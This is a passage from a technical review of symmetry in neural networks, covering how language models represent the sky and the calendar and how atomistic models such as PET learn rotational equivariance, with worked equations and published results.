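In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found a case with a continuous symmetry. They gave seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. Then they fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components of the activations to the objects' positions on the celestial sphere, leaving out one object at a time. In the best layers of six of the models, the map explained 65–85% of the variance in the positions, with median errors of 12–21°, compared with a typical constellation radius of 10–15°.

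Storan and colleagues point out that if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the symmetry group is all rotations in three dimensions, and its waves are the spherical harmonics. These come in blocks of 3, 5, 7 and so on, from smooth to finely varying. The first block is the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found. The theory predicts that the others follow in order of size.

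In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the first four principal components mostly contained the first block and the next four mostly contained the second, after which the third block began. The extra component in the first group largely separated stars from constellations. The second group was one short of the predicted five, so the match was good but not exact. The average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.92 for the first block and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models had the blocks in this order.

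The symmetry holds only loosely here. Averages over 10° bins of angular distance explained only 49% of the variance in the inner products between objects, compared with 0.2% after shuffling. As with ChordBERT, the inner products came from the activations, because nobody outside the companies knows how often these objects appear together in the training data.

Storan and colleagues looked for the pattern in 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with closeness in the sky. Embeddings from these four books, which total 131,000 words, placed the objects on the sphere with an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Selecting books by that correlation makes success more likely, so the result shows that some stargazing guides contain the pattern, not that astronomical writing in general does. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia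 sample, the correlation was close to zero. A simulation suggested that matching the sharpness found in the model would take 32 to 64 times as much text like the four guides, which seems a plausible amount for a large model's training data.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use the sphere for, and their evidence is correlational. On ordinary prompts, such as "the discovery of X is due to", the sphere was weaker and did not appear in the top eight components. When asked directly for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b placed over 70% of the objects within 1°, but it was the only model in which the sphere was hard to detect.

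### Do models calculate on the circles?

Before intervening on the months and weekdays, Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The questions paired every starting day or month with every number of steps up to one full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
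| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles and answers no better than chance, so having the geometry does not imply being able to calculate with it.

In the two more capable models, Engels and colleagues located the plane in which the activations at the day word, such as "Monday", best fitted a circle. They then moved a prompt's activation to another day's position in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new starting day almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about that day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle.

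Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by computing $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converting 14 to February. One might have expected it to rotate the calendar circle instead, because small networks trained on modular addition combine waves whose periods fit the cycle.

They trained a method to find small subspaces of the activations that hold the starting month, the number of steps or the answer. At the last word of the prompt, the starting month and the number of steps were present until layer 18, where the answer replaced them. The answer months did not reliably form a circle there until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

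Copying activations between prompts gave the clearest evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from the months question into an addition prompt made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, and never made a month more likely. The test also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September. These are the same element in $C_{12}$, so a calculation on the calendar circle would have given the same result for both.

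The waves in layer 18 have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12. Switching off 28 neurons that write these waves, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward block, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The model uses the same neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. An analyst who assumed that the calculation follows the calendar's symmetry would have searched for the wrong frequencies.

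The two sets of interventions are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the activations at the starting day or month, while Feucht and colleagues changed them at the end of the prompt. The model could read the month from a circle, add in decimal, and write the answer onto another circle. Researchers don't yet know how it turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues also caution that other models may work differently.

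### The space between the days

The weekdays have the symmetry $C_7$, which predicts seven points but nothing about the arcs between them. Researchers have often drawn a smooth curve through the points and treated the curve as the feature.

Some causal evidence supports doing so. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along such a curve in layer 28. When they moved from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas moving in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with changes in the output probabilities (0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months) than straight-line distances did (0.89 and 0.53).

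But layer 28 is close to the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in a similar way at layer 2, and the output changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. The smoothness at layer 28 may therefore reflect how activations turn into word probabilities more than how the model encodes days.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything the model might represent on the arcs between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activations towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle recorded continuous time. The shift is real but at most about 6° for explicit clock times, whereas neighbouring days are 44–60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" cause shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train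 by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model encodes the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

Sentences that express uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it towards the other day. Uncertainty therefore does not fill the arcs between days either.

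In ordinary web text, the points for each weekday were at first widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues swapped the final weekday of each excerpt for the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter shrank from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters. The preceding words had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle, so the circle shows up in how the days differ within one context. An analyst who pools activations from many contexts can miss it.

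## Atomistic models that learn rotation from data

The symmetries behind the months, chords and stars were regularities in text and music, and they held only approximately. Physics provides exact ones. Turning an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms turn with it. If $x$ lists the atoms' positions and $g$ is any rotation or reflection, then

$$E(gx) = E(x), \qquad F(gx) = g\,F(x).$$

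Atomistic models predict energies, forces and other properties from the positions and chemical elements of atoms. Researchers train them on the results of slow quantum-mechanical calculations, then use them to simulate molecules and materials much faster. These models are a strong test of learned equivariance because physics determines how every output must change when any input is rotated.

### Leaving rotation out of the architecture

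Many atomistic models build in rotational symmetry, usually with irreps of 3D rotations. Some recent ones don't, the best known being AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 attached a local coordinate frame to each amino acid. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) replaces the frame-based part with a network that learns to remove noise from raw atomic coordinates and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures. Abramson and colleagues found that the architecture didn't need invariance or equivariance to rotations or shifts, so they left these out for simplicity. The model's high accuracy supports that decision, but it doesn't measure how consistently the network treats rotated inputs. They also run the model from several random seeds, partly to make sure that molecules have the correct handedness.

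Developers leave rotational symmetry out of their models more often than other symmetries. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) explain this by estimating how many transformed copies of a structure a model would have to see to learn each symmetry. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (Å), roughly a tenth of the radius of a small atom.

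| Symmetry | Estimated copies |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a central point | 2 |
| Rotation, with neighbours up to 4 Å away | $4\pi \cdot 4^2 / 0.1^2 \approx 20{,}000$ |
| Shifts within a repeating 10 Å cell | $(10/0.1)^3 = 10^6$ |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | $30! \approx 3 \times 10^{32}$ |

The figure for rotations is too low because it counts only the directions in which one atom can lie. The structure can also spin about that direction, and including this third degree of freedom at the same resolution would multiply the figure by about 250. Rotations would then need more copies than shifts. A better argument, which Bigi and colleagues also make, is that large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Shifts are also easy to build in, since a model can use the atoms' relative positions.

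For each atom, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET) turns every neighbour into a token containing the distance, the vector pointing to that neighbour and the chemical elements. A transformer then combines the tokens. Shifting or reordering the atoms does not affect the result, but the architecture does not enforce rotational symmetry. PET learns it by training on randomly rotated structures.

### Equivariance error and character projections

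To study what PET had learned, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, used two measures. The equivariance error $A$ applies to outputs, for which physics specifies $\rho(g)$. As with the Lie derivative, one transforms the input by $g$, runs the model and undoes the transformation on the output, which gives $b(g) = \rho(g)^{-1} f(gx)$. $A$ is the standard deviation of $b(g)$ over the whole group:

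$$A(f,x) = \sqrt{\big\langle \| b(g) - \bar b \|_2^2 \big\rangle_g}\,,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the group and $\bar b$ is the average of $b(g)$. For rotations in three dimensions, Domina and colleagues compute the averages over a carefully chosen grid of orientations.

Suppose a model predicts a force at four orientations, and rotating the predictions back to the original orientation gives $(10,0)$, $(11,0)$, $(9,0)$ and $(10,0)$. Their average is $(10,0)$ and $A = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. If the true force is $(12,0)$, the mean squared error over the four orientations is 4.5, of which 4 is the squared error of the average prediction and 0.5 is $A^2$. The mean squared error always splits this way, so $A^2$ is the part that averaging over orientations would remove. A model that always predicts zero has $A = 0$, so a low $A$ means little unless the model is also accurate.

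Hidden layers need a different measure, because nobody knows in advance how their activations should transform. The character projection $B_\alpha$ measures how much of a layer's activation varies with orientation in the way that irrep $\alpha$ does. If $t(x)$ is the vector of activations, $d_\alpha$ the dimension of the irrep and $\chi_\alpha(g)$ its character, which is the trace of the matrix $\rho_\alpha(g)$, then

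$$B_\alpha(t,x) = d_\alpha^2\,\Big\langle \big\| \big\langle \chi_\alpha(h^{-1})\,t(hgx) \big\rangle_h \big\|_2^2 \Big\rangle_g , \qquad \sum_\alpha B_\alpha = \big\langle \|t(gx)\|_2^2 \big\rangle_g .$$

The inner average is like a Fourier coefficient, with the character in place of a wave. In the second equation, the projections add up to the layer's average squared length, so dividing each one by that total gives its share.

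The four edge detectors from the start of the report give a small example with the group $C_4$. If an image produces activations $(8,4,0,0)$, the 0-degree detector reads 8, 0, 0 and 4 in succession as the image turns. These four readings split into the same three parts as before.

| Turn of the image | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
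| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Rotating pair | 4 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 10 |
| Alternating pattern | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The shares are therefore 45%, 50% and 5%, where the rotating pair's share combines those of its two complex irreps. The other three detectors give the same readings in a shifted order, so they have the same shares.

Unlike the Lie derivative, this calculation doesn't require guessing how the hidden activations transform. But every layer has such shares, whether or not it is equivariant, so $B$ describes a layer's content rather than its errors. Content of the wrong type is an error in an output, but an output can still be wrong when all its content is of the right type. For example, a model that reversed the left-right component of every force would still produce outputs of pure vector type, and only $A$ would reveal the mistake.

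### PET from its inputs to its outputs

For 3D rotations and reflections, each irrep has an angular order $\lambda$ and a sign $\sigma$. Order 0 is a single number that rotation doesn't change, order 1 is an arrow, and higher orders vary more finely with direction. Ordinary scalars and vectors have $\sigma = +1$. Mirror-sensitive quantities, which have $\sigma = -1$, rotate the same way but pick up an extra minus sign under reflection. For example, rotating a molecule doesn't change its handedness, but reflecting it reverses it.

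Domina and colleagues trained PET from scratch for 2,000 epochs on MAD-1.5, a dataset of diverse molecules and materials. The model predicted energies, forces and stress. Stress describes how strongly a material pushes or pulls in each direction, and has a scalar part, related to pressure, and a part of order 2. Models often obtain forces by differentiating the energy, which guarantees equivariant forces if the energy is invariant. PET instead predicted forces and stress directly, so it had to learn their transformation rules separately.

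On test structures, PET's median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, so most of its error is the same at every orientation. The squared equivariance error and the squared remaining error add up to the squared total error. Even at a ratio of 31%, removing all dependence on orientation would therefore lower the total error by only about 5%.

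The character projections trace how the network builds up these outputs:

| Stage of the trained network | Content |
|---|---|
| Distance and arrow for each neighbour | scalars and vectors only |
| Small network applied to each neighbour separately | some higher orders, nothing mirror-sensitive |
| Attention between neighbours | more high-order content and some weak mirror-sensitive content, especially in the features of atom pairs |
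| Combined features, shared by all outputs | mostly scalar, with little above order 2 |
| Nonlinear network for each output | a richer mixture again, especially for forces |
| Final linear readout | mostly the irreps that the output needs |

The lack of mirror-sensitive content before attention follows from geometry. Reflecting an arrow in a plane that contains it leaves the arrow unchanged. A scalar that depends only on that arrow must therefore stay the same, but a mirror-sensitive scalar must also change sign under reflection, so it can only be zero. Two arrows starting from the same atom always lie in a common plane, so the same argument applies to them. A nonzero mirror-sensitive scalar requires at least three arrows, as in the triple product $r_1 \cdot (r_2 \times r_3)$.

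Scalar content was the largest part of the randomly initialised network's outputs and remained so for roughly the first 20 epochs, even for forces, which should contain none. This early dominance therefore comes mostly from the architecture and its inputs. The force output then switched abruptly to vector content, and at the same point the non-scalar part of the energy fell almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200. For the scalar part of the stress, $A$ rose during training because the first predictions were close to zero and so trivially invariant.

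The projections show which kinds of content a layer has, but not which features carry it. If 50% of a layer is vector content, that could be one strong vector feature or hundreds of weak ones, and an analyst would still need other methods to find out what those features encode.

### Two targets that exposed the gaps

PET's mirror-sensitive and high-order content was weak, which suggested that the model would struggle with outputs that need such content. Domina and colleagues tested this prediction with two targets.

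The first target was a mirror-sensitive scalar, the sum of triple products of bond vectors, for 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a molecule with one carbon atom bonded to hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. Although the formula is simple, the error hardly changed for about 120 epochs. Mirror-sensitive content then appeared suddenly in the shared features, the later features and the output, and the error began to fall steeply. Domina and colleagues compare the delay to grokking, except that here the training error stalled too. They suggest that weak mirror-sensitive features receive weak training signals until they are large enough to reinforce themselves.

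The change in the output alone would be poor evidence for this explanation, since any accurate prediction of a mirror-sensitive target must be mirror-sensitive. The shared features changed at the same time, which is more informative. This indicates that the model had difficulty constructing the features, not reading them out, though it doesn't establish why constructing them took so long.

The second target was the order-8 part of the electron density around each atom in organic molecules. Standard PET made no progress in 2,000 epochs and ended up predicting values near zero. Its equivariance error fell as its predictions approached zero, which could have misled anyone who looked only at $A$. The character projections showed that training failed because the network received only scalars and vectors and generated too little order-8 content from them.

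Domina and colleagues then described each neighbour with spherical harmonics, the waves on a sphere from the night-sky example, instead of a distance and an arrow. Harmonics up to order 2 did not help, but the network learned the target with orders up to 4 or 8. This is better evidence than the heatmaps of content because the rest of the architecture stayed the same. Order 4 was probably enough because multiplying two functions can add their orders, just as squaring a wave with four cycles per turn gives one with eight.

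The failure seems to occur only when the network learns a high order in isolation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, trained PET on several other properties, including electron densities with all orders from 0 to 4. The extra harmonics made little difference, so they kept the standard inputs. Perhaps the network learns features for the lower orders that it can use to build the higher ones.

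Built-in equivariance can also leave a model without the features it needs to fit its target. Equivariant networks usually limit the order of their internal features to save computation, and reach higher orders by multiplying features together. Abbott and colleagues tested this approach on the electronic structure of slightly distorted gold crystals, where the target has parts up to order 6. They fitted each model to one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others. MACE, a widely used equivariant network, often did no better than predicting zero on the parts above its internal limit. In a perfect gold crystal, each atom's surroundings are so symmetric that all features of orders 1 to 3 cancel, leaving nothing useful to multiply. PET learned every order, except that its smallest version failed on the highest until it had a separate output network for each irrep.

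### Correcting the readout

PET's last features still contain irreps that the output doesn't need, and the final linear layer has to filter them out. Domina and colleagues propose refitting only this layer after training. If $\phi(x)$ are the last features, $\theta$ the readout weights and $y$ the correct answer, they minimise

$$\big\langle \| \rho(g)^{-1}\theta^{\top}\phi(gx) - y \|_2^2 \big\rangle_g + \gamma A^2 ,$$

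summed over the training data. The first term is the squared error averaged over orientations, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily the fit penalises symmetry breaking. Both terms are quadratic in $\theta$, so the best weights have an exact formula and need only one pass through the data.

The correction halved the equivariance error of the stress's scalar part, while raising its total error by less than 1%. It helped only slightly for most other outputs. PET had learned stress last, and training had not fully converged, so the readout probably still had obvious room for improvement.

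Abbott and colleagues later found even smaller gains for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shieldings, which describe how electrons screen a nucleus from a magnetic field. Refitting the readout lowered the equivariance error for carbon by 2–11%. Giving each irrep its own output network lowered it by 13–25% in the two larger models, but the error also varied by 7–13% between training runs. Most of the remaining error is therefore in the features, where a linear readout cannot remove it. When $N$ independently trained models were averaged, the equivariance error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which fits the earlier results on ensembles, but the computation grows with $N$.

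### Why certification gives the same models a score of zero

PET looks much worse in a comparison of 64 atomistic models from October 2026. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested each model against properties that the true energy must have whatever the material. For rotation, they took a cluster of 13 atoms, turned it in eight random ways, and measured the average inconsistency $d_E$ in the energy and $d_F$ in the forces. The score is

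$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d_E}{1\ \text{meV}} + \frac{d_F}{1\ \text{meV/Å}}\right)\right],$$

where a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. They averaged the score over clusters of ten chemical elements.

| Model family | Rotation score |
|---|---|
| MACE, GRACE, NequIP, Allegro and SevenNet (rotation built in) | above 0.98, mostly near 1 |
| MatterSim (invariant inputs) | 0.82–0.90 |
| PET, ORB and AllScAIP (rotation learned) | 0.000 |

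A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model completely failed to learn the symmetry, because the score falls exponentially as the combined inconsistency grows. An inconsistency of 1 gives a score of 0.37, and one of 10 gives 0.00005. To average 0.000 over ten elements, a model must have an inconsistency above about 5 on every element, but values of 8 and 600 would both appear as 0.000 in the published table.

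The two studies also compare the symmetry error with different quantities. Domina and colleagues divide it by the model's total error, while Hänseroth and Dreßler compare it with a fixed, very small amount. A model can therefore have a symmetry error well below its total error and still get a certification score of almost zero. For example, if a model has a typical force error of 50 meV/Å and 31% of that depends on orientation, the inconsistency is about 15 meV/Å and the score is below one in a million.

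The fixed scale still detects broken rotational symmetry. Hänseroth and Dreßler added an artificial preference for one direction to a simple formula for the forces between atoms. The energy of the test cluster stayed the same under rotation, but the forces no longer rotated with the cluster, and the score fell from 1 to 0. A different change, which made the energy less accurate but respected rotation, left the score at 1. Limited numerical precision cannot explain the zeros, because several equivariant models with the same precision score above 0.99.

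The choice of test structures also matters, because models that learn a symmetry from data are likely to follow it less closely on unusual inputs, such as an isolated cluster of 13 atoms cut from a crystal. Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated copies to the training data. PET already trains on random rotations, so following this advice would mean more training or more varied structures.

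An equivariant design did not guarantee a high score. Two versions of EquiformerV2, a transformer designed to be equivariant, scored only 0.05 and 0.02. The comparison does not explain why, but one possible cause is that the model's nonlinearity samples features at a finite number of points on a sphere, which can produce aliasing much as a pixel grid does.

A separate test covered reflections, using a crystal in which only mirror symmetry forces one component of the stress to be zero. Two PET models scored low, at 0.03 and 0.30, but so did some models with built-in rotation equivariance. DPA-4-Pro, for example, scored 0.04 on reflections and 0.99 on rotations. Such a model enforces rotational symmetry but has to learn reflections. Averaging the stress over the structure and its inverted copy removes the error but doubles the computation.

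The overall ranking uses the geometric mean of a model's scores, so one near-zero score outweighs many good ones. PET-OAM-XL scores 0.11 overall, but the arithmetic mean of its scores is 0.75. The separate scores are more useful to an analyst than either mean.

### When small violations matter in a simulation

Whether an error of a few meV matters depends on what else acts on the atoms. In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) trained PET on 1,593 configurations of bulk water and used it for three kinds of simulation.

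The violation was clearest for a single water molecule in empty space, which was unlike anything in the training data. With no external torque, the molecule's angular momentum should stay constant, but a small false torque slowly changed its direction. At constant temperature, some orientations were also more likely than others, although the differences in free energy were only a fraction of the typical thermal energy.

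In liquid water, which resembled the training data, the preference almost disappeared. Averaging the predictions over 36 rotations and reflections did not detectably change the liquid's structure or how quickly its molecules moved and turned. In ice, the symmetry error in relative energies was about 0.02 meV per molecule, while the structures differed by about 0.3 meV. Averaging changed the forces on the initial ice structures by less than 1 meV/Å. A specialised PET model can therefore be consistent, even by a fairly strict standard, when the material is close enough to its training data.

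Perfectly symmetric crystals are more difficult. If a transformation leaves a structure unchanged, so that $gx = x$, then equivariance requires

$$f(x) = f(gx) = \rho(g)\,f(x).$$

The output must therefore be unchanged by $g$ as well. Only the zero vector is unchanged by every rotation of a cube, so the force on each atom in a simple cubic arrangement must be exactly zero. If a model violates the symmetry slightly, the resulting error is the only force it predicts there, even if that error would be negligible beside ordinary forces.

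Bigi and colleagues demonstrate this with titanium in the body-centred cubic arrangement, which has an atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. This arrangement is unstable at low temperature, but a search for the lowest energy using an equivariant model stays there because symmetry cancels every push away from it. PET predicts a slightly uneven stress, which deforms the crystal until it reaches a different, locally stable arrangement. Averaging over rotations and reflections delayed this but did not prevent it. This may help someone looking for stable materials, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to study the cubic crystal.

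The effect is common enough to disrupt automated work. Bigi and colleagues used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures and checked their symmetry with software. With forces derived from the energy, 70% kept their original symmetry at the default tolerance of 0.01 Å and 88% at 0.1 Å. With directly predicted forces, the figures were 16% and 81%. Many of the changes were therefore tiny distortions, but they can still cause software to classify a crystal differently and choose the wrong settings for later steps, such as calculating its vibrations.

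A researcher who knows the crystal's symmetry can reduce the error by removing the part of the predicted force that violates it. In a long simulation, randomly rotating the structure before each prediction stops the errors from always pushing in the same direction. Langer and colleagues found that this removed the preferred orientations in liquid water, and that ordinary temperature control compensated for the small amount of noise it added.

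With rotational averaging, PET identified stable materials about as well as the best equivariant models, with an F1 score of 0.924 compared with 0.925 for the leader. The averaging noticeably affected only the accuracy of the relaxed structures. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's scaling study, by contrast, built-in equivariance helped more as computation grew, but that study did not include standard transformers.

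### Orientation dependence as a warning sign

Energies and forces are a fairly easy case because they involve only low orders. Abbott and colleagues found that the equivariance error was also a small part of the total error for molecular dipoles, polarizabilities and NMR shieldings. But for the order-3 and order-4 parts of the electron density, it was at least half as large as the error left after averaging over orientations. Making the model larger reduced both errors by similar factors, so their ratio stayed about the same.

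The total energy calculated from the density hardly changed with orientation, because small errors in the density have almost no effect on it. But such errors directly affect the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. In the most accurate models, the dipole moment's variation with orientation reached about half the total error on familiar kinds of molecule.

These variations can also help to find unreliable predictions. Abbott and colleagues predicted infrared and Raman spectra, which show how strongly each vibration absorbs or scatters light, for 7,184 molecules. They rotated the molecules with the worst-predicted spectra to 24 orientations and found that these spectra depended much more on orientation than well-predicted ones did. The strong peak with the largest error was among the three most orientation-sensitive peaks in 44 of 61 infrared spectra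 and 105 of 126 Raman spectra, compared with 14 and 57 expected by chance.

Yet averaging over orientations clearly improved only one of the molecules they screened. The symmetry breaking was therefore mostly a symptom of poor learning, probably because similar molecules were rare in the training data. Domina and colleagues saw a related pattern in a model that classifies particle tracks in a neutrino detector. Points whose class changed when the whole event was rotated tended to be in small structures that the model already classified unreliably. In both cases, a researcher can detect this sensitivity to rotation without knowing the correct answer, but cannot use it to find predictions that are equally wrong at every orientation.

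## When an unstated symmetry misleads the analyst

Physics determines which symmetry an atomistic model should obey, so its users know what to test. In other settings, an analyst can easily overlook a symmetry and draw a wrong conclusion from a correct calculation. The symmetry may be in the data, where two inputs represent the same object, such as a molecule with its atoms listed in two different orders. It may be in the stimulus set, where a transformation maps the whole set of test inputs onto itself even though the individual inputs represent different things. For example, rotating every picture in a set of lines at all angles by 90 degrees gives the same set, but turns a vertical line into a horizontal one. The symmetry may also be in the network's own coordinates, where one can rewrite a layer's activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, leaving the inputs and outputs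 unchanged.

### Copies of one object that lie far apart

An autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, its code, and rebuilds the input from that code. Researchers often plot, average or cluster the codes to see how a network organises its data. *Interpreting Equivariant Representations* (Hansen, Calissano and Feragen, 2024) shows how this goes wrong when the encoder is equivariant, meaning that transforming an input also transforms its code. One object then has many codes, and the one the analyst sees depends on how the object was recorded.

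Suppose a two-atom molecule's code has one number for each atom, so listing the atoms in the other order swaps the numbers. If molecule A has the code $(1,5)$ or $(5,1)$, depending on the order, and molecule B has the code $(3,3)$, then A's two codes are 5.7 apart, but each is only 2.8 from B's. A clustering algorithm that uses these distances would therefore treat each code for A as closer to B than to A's other code. Averaging A's two codes gives $(3,3)$, which is B's code.

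The distance that ignores the order of the atoms is

$$d(z_1, z_2) = \min_{g \in G} \| z_1 - g z_2 \| ,$$

which is 0 between the two copies of A and 2.8 between A and B. Gorton's similarity score for crosscoder features uses the same idea, taking the best match over all transformations. But nine atoms have 362,880 orders, and a list of distances does not give an analyst points to plot or average. Hansen and colleagues therefore look for an invariant projection, a function that sends all copies of an object to the same ordinary vector.

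For these codes, sorting the numbers is enough. Both copies of A become $(1,5)$, and the ordinary distance between sorted codes equals $d$ exactly. If one code contains $x_1 \le x_2$ and another contains $y_1 \le y_2$, pairing these numbers crosswise instead of in order increases the squared distance by $2(x_2 - x_1)(y_2 - y_1)$. This is never negative, so no other order brings the codes closer. Every point on a straight line between two sorted codes is also sorted, so averages and interpolations make sense.

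Many other invariant projections lose information. For example, averaging the numbers in each code gives 3 for both A and B, and a function that always outputs zero is also invariant.

Hansen and colleagues tested sorting on QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. When they plotted the first two principal components, molecules with similar properties were scattered in the raw codes, while the sorted codes from the same network showed clear gradients. Predicting a molecule's properties from its nearest neighbours also worked better with sorted codes than with raw codes or several common ways of pooling them. In 10,000 interpolations between pairs of molecules, the decoded molecules changed more smoothly when the codes were sorted.

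The researchers shuffled the atoms at random before encoding them. Shuffling tests the mathematical point well but probably exaggerates the practical damage, since a dataset that lists atoms in a consistent order would already align many of the codes. Their autoencoder also gave each atom only one number. With two, sorting each column separately would give the same result for a molecule with atom codes $(1,10)$ and $(2,20)$ and one with atom codes $(1,20)$ and $(2,10)$.

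When no simple projection preserves distances, Hansen and colleagues suggest random linear maps that satisfy the invariance constraint. They tried this on a steerable network that classifies rotated handwritten digits. The raw activations showed little structure, but the digits separated clearly after the projection, and a nearest-neighbour classifier became more accurate. A linear invariant map discards everything except the invariant irreps. That probably did little harm here because the network's own classifier begins with an invariant linear map, so training had to encode the digit's identity in those irreps. Another network might store important information in the relative directions of its vector features, which these projections would miss.

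The problem can also arise without an equivariant architecture. Hansen and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on rotated digits and plotted one of its hidden layers. The classes separated well when the test digits were upright and much less well when they were randomly rotated. Upright digits are already aligned, but most kinds of image have no such alignment. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the right projection for a given architecture may not be clear.

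### Test stimuli that map onto themselves

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron makes little sense, because their neurons come in different orders. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience therefore often compare representational similarity matrices (RSMs). They show both networks the same stimuli, compute the inner product of the activations for every pair of stimuli in each network, and compare the two resulting matrices, for instance with CKA. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can do the same job equally well and still have quite different RSMs.

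Their simplest example has four neurons that encode an angle $\theta$. Neuron $i$ has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\theta - \theta_i))$, where the preferred angles $\theta_i$ are 90 degrees apart, starting from an offset $\varphi$. If all angles are equally common, nothing in the task favours one offset over another, so two training runs may well end up with different offsets.

| Offset | Activations at 0° | Activations at 90° | Inner product |
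|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

An analyst would conclude that the first network represents the two stimuli as unrelated and the second represents them as partly alike. With stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the CKA between the networks is 0.82 instead of 1. Yet a linear readout can recover the angle perfectly from either network by subtracting the activations of opposite neurons and correcting for the offset.

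Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the table stays the same for all stimuli if and only if the symmetry acts on the activations as an orthogonal matrix. Changing the offset by 90 degrees only reorders the four neurons, which is an orthogonal operation, but no single matrix reproduces a change of 45 degrees. They also prove that the offset does not affect performance on any task that respects the symmetry, provided the readout turns with the offset. This also holds with noise, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through the activations.

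The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added. For $n$ neurons of this kind, with $n$ a multiple of four, the normalised similarity varies with the offset by at most

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n} ,$$

which is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.025 for 16. One might therefore expect large networks to be safe. But neurons that respond to a narrower range of angles bring the effect back, and training can leave few distinct neurons. In small autoencoders with 15 hidden neurons, noisy training made the neurons line up in four directions, while a penalty on activity silenced all but four. The offset then kept drifting as training continued, and the table changed with it.

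The best evidence comes from 1,000 autoencoders that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's offset from its neurons' responses. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, the size of the offset had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity between two stimuli 25 degrees apart, but only 0.03 with the reconstruction loss. Across pairs of networks, CKA fell as the difference in offset grew (correlation −0.91). These results are very clear, but they come from small networks and a single image.

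Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also rotated images shown to three pretrained vision models, including ResNet-18 and DINOv2, and found that the tables depended on the starting angle. This is weaker evidence of a misleading comparison, because those models were trained mostly on upright photographs and may really process rotated ones differently. They present the result only as proof that the dependence exists in such models.

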